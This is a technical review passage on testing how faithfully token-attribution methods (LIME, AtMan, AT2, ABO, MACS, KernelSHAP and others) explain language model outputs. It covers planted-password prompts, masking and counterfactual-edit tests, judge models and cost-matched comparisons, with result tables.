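One check is to compare the top-ranked words with the words that people marked as evidence. This tests plausibility, meaning whether an explanation looks right to a person, so a faithful explanation can score badly. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier of newsgroup posts about religion relied on the word "Posting", which is unrelated to the topic. LIME correctly highlighted the word, but an annotator would not have marked it as evidence.

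Basu and Chakraborty looked for a connection between the two properties in three models. For each example, they measured how much the top-ranked words overlapped with the words people had marked, and correlated this with the win rate. All three correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation but probably not one of 0.14 or more.

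The details of such a comparison can also favour some methods. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MACS, which takes the largest attention weight that any head puts on a word in each layer and multiplies these values across the layers. On 350 questions from SQuAD, Lan and colleagues measured how highly each method ranked the answer within the passage. MACS scored 0.60, AttnLRP 0.57, AtMan 0.32 and random scores 0.11. But they counted only the token of the reply at which each method did best. This gave an advantage to MACS and AttnLRP, which produce new scores for every token, over AtMan, which produces one set of scores for the whole reply.

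### Prompts in which the responsible words are known

A more direct approach is to build a prompt so that only certain words can determine the answer, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did when they planted instructions in documents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hide a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long unrelated text and ask for the password at the end. After checking that the model answers correctly, they compute

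$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{scores of the system prompt, the planted sentence and the question}}{\text{total of all scores}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues report that existing methods put most of their total score on irrelevant text, and that this gets sharply worse as prompts grow. Much of the decline comes from how the hit ratio is defined, because a longer prompt has more irrelevant tokens, and even tiny scores add up over thousands of them. The last two columns of the table below correct for this by showing how many times higher the average relevant token scored than the average irrelevant one, calculated from the hit ratios for Llama-2-7B. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from random samples, and ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

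| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant vs irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant vs irrelevant, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

By this measure, only AtMan gets worse with length. The low hit ratios are a problem for anyone who reads the scores as shares of influence, but a method can have a low ratio and still rank the planted sentence first.

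ABO finds numbers to add to the tokens' attention scores that make the original answer more likely, with a penalty for raising many tokens at once. The penalty concentrates the scores on a few tokens, which raises the hit ratio. But ABO also did best in a test that used only the tokens' rankings. Zhang and colleagues deleted the 95 percent of tokens with the lowest scores from long question-answering prompts and had Qwen3-14B answer from the rest. It answered 51.2 percent of the questions correctly with ABO's selection, 36.2 percent with AT2's, 34.1 percent with AtMan's and 10.1 percent with that of a gradient method. When they deleted only half of the tokens, all four methods scored between 79 and 82 percent, so the milder test barely distinguished them.

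Planted prompts are also easier than most real ones. Looking up a password requires no reasoning, and the password appears only once in the prompt. Planting it in two places would show which methods still work when information is repeated.

### When the test resembles the method

A method that scores words by masking has an advantage in a test that also masks words. Suppose replacing a full stop with a mask token changes a model's output a lot, but deleting the full stop barely changes it. Masking gives the full stop a high score, and a test that uses the same mask token wrongly confirms that score. Noiser may have a similar advantage in a test that blanks out parts of embeddings, and XPrompt has a more direct one, because it optimizes the measure used to judge it.

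A method that perturbs the input in the same way as the test has an advantage, but it can still do worse than other methods. You et al. used the same masking for their leave-one-out scores and their removal test, and leave-one-out still did much worse than LRP on longer reviews. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* advises comparing methods under identical perturbations. This is necessary because removal results depend on whether the test deletes words or replaces them. But identical perturbations can still suit one method better than another, so it is worth repeating the test with a kind of perturbation that none of the methods used.

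### Retraining the model

Tests that leave gaps in a prompt also have the out-of-distribution problem. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on partly erased inputs so that gaps are no longer new to it. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* notes that this is expensive and often impractical. Researchers cannot retrain a large language model for every attribution method they want to test, and users of a closed model cannot retrain it at all.

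Retraining also changes what the test measures. If "doctor" is missing from the training data, the new model may learn to rely on "patient", even if the original never did. F-Fidelity, a later method, needs only fine-tuning, but Basu and Chakraborty say this still takes hours for each dataset. They add that F-Fidelity measures how faithful the scores would be if the model could handle damaged inputs, rather than how faithful they are for the model people use.

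*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of masking and the model saw masked text during training. A developer can meet the training condition when building a new model, but the definition doesn't help with existing models that never saw masked text.

### Fluent edits instead of gaps

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* replaces the important words with new ones that fit the sentence. The study used two versions of Gemma-2b to classify film reviews and news articles, one fine-tuned on the task and the other a general instruction-following model. A separate editor model replaced the words, after being fine-tuned to fill in masked words so that the text matches a given label.

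1. Mask the 10 percent of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps so that the text fits the label Gemma considered second most likely.
3. Run Gemma on the new text. If its answer has not changed, mask another 10 percent and repeat, up to 50 percent.

A method is more faithful when the editor needs fewer tokens. To check whether the edited texts were typical inputs for Gemma, the study counted how many were less likely than 99 percent of the original sentences. The ranges in the next table cover three attribution methods, and those in the first row also cover three editor models.

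| Change to the important words | Abnormal texts, fine-tuned Gemma | Abnormal texts, instruction-following Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by an editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Erased | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Hidden from attention | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Replaced by a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Replaced by an unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |

Fine-tuning weakens a model's general knowledge of language, so the fine-tuned model's low rates may mean that it has become worse at recognizing strange text, and not that it handles gaps well. For the instruction-following model, the choice of replacement also changed which attribution method ranked best. Rankings from the three editors agreed closely with one another, while those from erasing, masking and hiding words agreed poorly.

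The rankings also changed between the two versions of Gemma. This table gives the average percentage of tokens that the smallest editor had to change. Cases where the answer never changed count as 50%. Erasure is leave-one-out with the word's embedding set to zero.

| Method | Short reviews, fine-tuned | Short reviews, instruction-following | Long reviews, fine-tuned | Long reviews, instruction-following |
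|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 |

Gradient norms were best on both short and long reviews for the fine-tuned model. For the other version, erasure was best on short reviews and gradient × input on long ones, but the differences were small, and every method was within about four points of random scores. On news articles, no method consistently beat random scores for the instruction-following model. KernelSHAP, the only method in the table that changes several words at once, hardly beat random scores anywhere. Part of the reason may be that it used few masks, which would make its scores mostly noise.

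An editor that makes fluent edits may change the answer by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier, as the study acknowledges. It may also change the answer by inserting a word like "not" wherever it fits, even if the original answer didn't depend on any word there. The study tested only classification, and it is unclear what the editor should aim for when the output is a long reply.

### Masking inside the attention mechanism

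Lan and colleagues leave the text unchanged and prevent every position from attending to the chosen words, so later words keep their positions and the model does not read an unfamiliar placeholder. They hide up to 20 percent of the words, once starting with those scored most important and once with those scored least important, and measure how much the new replies resemble the original. Each run gives a curve of resemblance against the share of words hidden, and the result of the check is the difference between the areas under the two curves.

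On ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, AttnLRP and MACS both scored 0.32, attention rollout scored 0.08 and AtMan scored 0.06. AtMan did badly even though it also works by suppressing attention. Hiding the words it ranked lowest (average similarity 0.84) did almost as much damage as hiding those it ranked highest (0.78).

With this kind of masking, 63 to 81 percent of inputs were still abnormal for the instruction-following Gemma, so it does not solve the out-of-distribution problem. Hiding a word also changes how much attention the model gives to each remaining word. Huang and Chan suggest running the test a second time with the attention weights fixed at their original values, so that only the content of the hidden words is removed. Comparing the two results shows how much of the effect comes from the change in attention. Both versions of the test require an open model.

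### Asking a judge model

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues have Llama-3.3-70B guess the completion from each method's top words, which avoids running the original model on damaged text. Occlusion did best on this test, followed by Noiser and then LIME. They nevertheless claim in their conclusion that Noiser did best on this measure. Noiser leads only on a second measure, which adds up the scores of the selected words in the cases Llama guessed correctly. This favors methods that concentrate their scores.

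The judge's answer shows whether the words are enough for the judge, which is usually much larger than the model being explained. For the test sentence "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", a 70-billion-parameter model can predict "basketball" from the name alone, but a model with half a billion parameters may have needed "sport" as well. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues describe the test as a measure of plausibility. It is useful for checking, without hiring annotators, whether an explanation makes sense.

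### Comparing methods at the same cost

These evaluations do not show which perturbation method gives the best scores for a given number of model runs. Basu and Chakraborty test only attention and gradients. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) removes top-ranked tokens from prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, but the methods it compares rely on gradients, attention or the model's internal vectors. Zhang and colleagues include AtMan, AT2 and TokenSHAP, but these methods need very different numbers of runs. For a 4,000-token prompt, AtMan needs about 4,000 runs, AT2 needs less than one after its training, and the number for TokenSHAP depends on how many samples the user draws.

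Butler and colleagues gave ProxySPEX, SPEX and LASSO equal numbers of masks, but they were evaluating their own method. They also measured $R^2$ on test masks drawn the same way as ProxySPEX's training masks. A stricter comparison would add leave-one-out and chunk searches, give every method the same number of model calls, and include prompts with planted redundancies.
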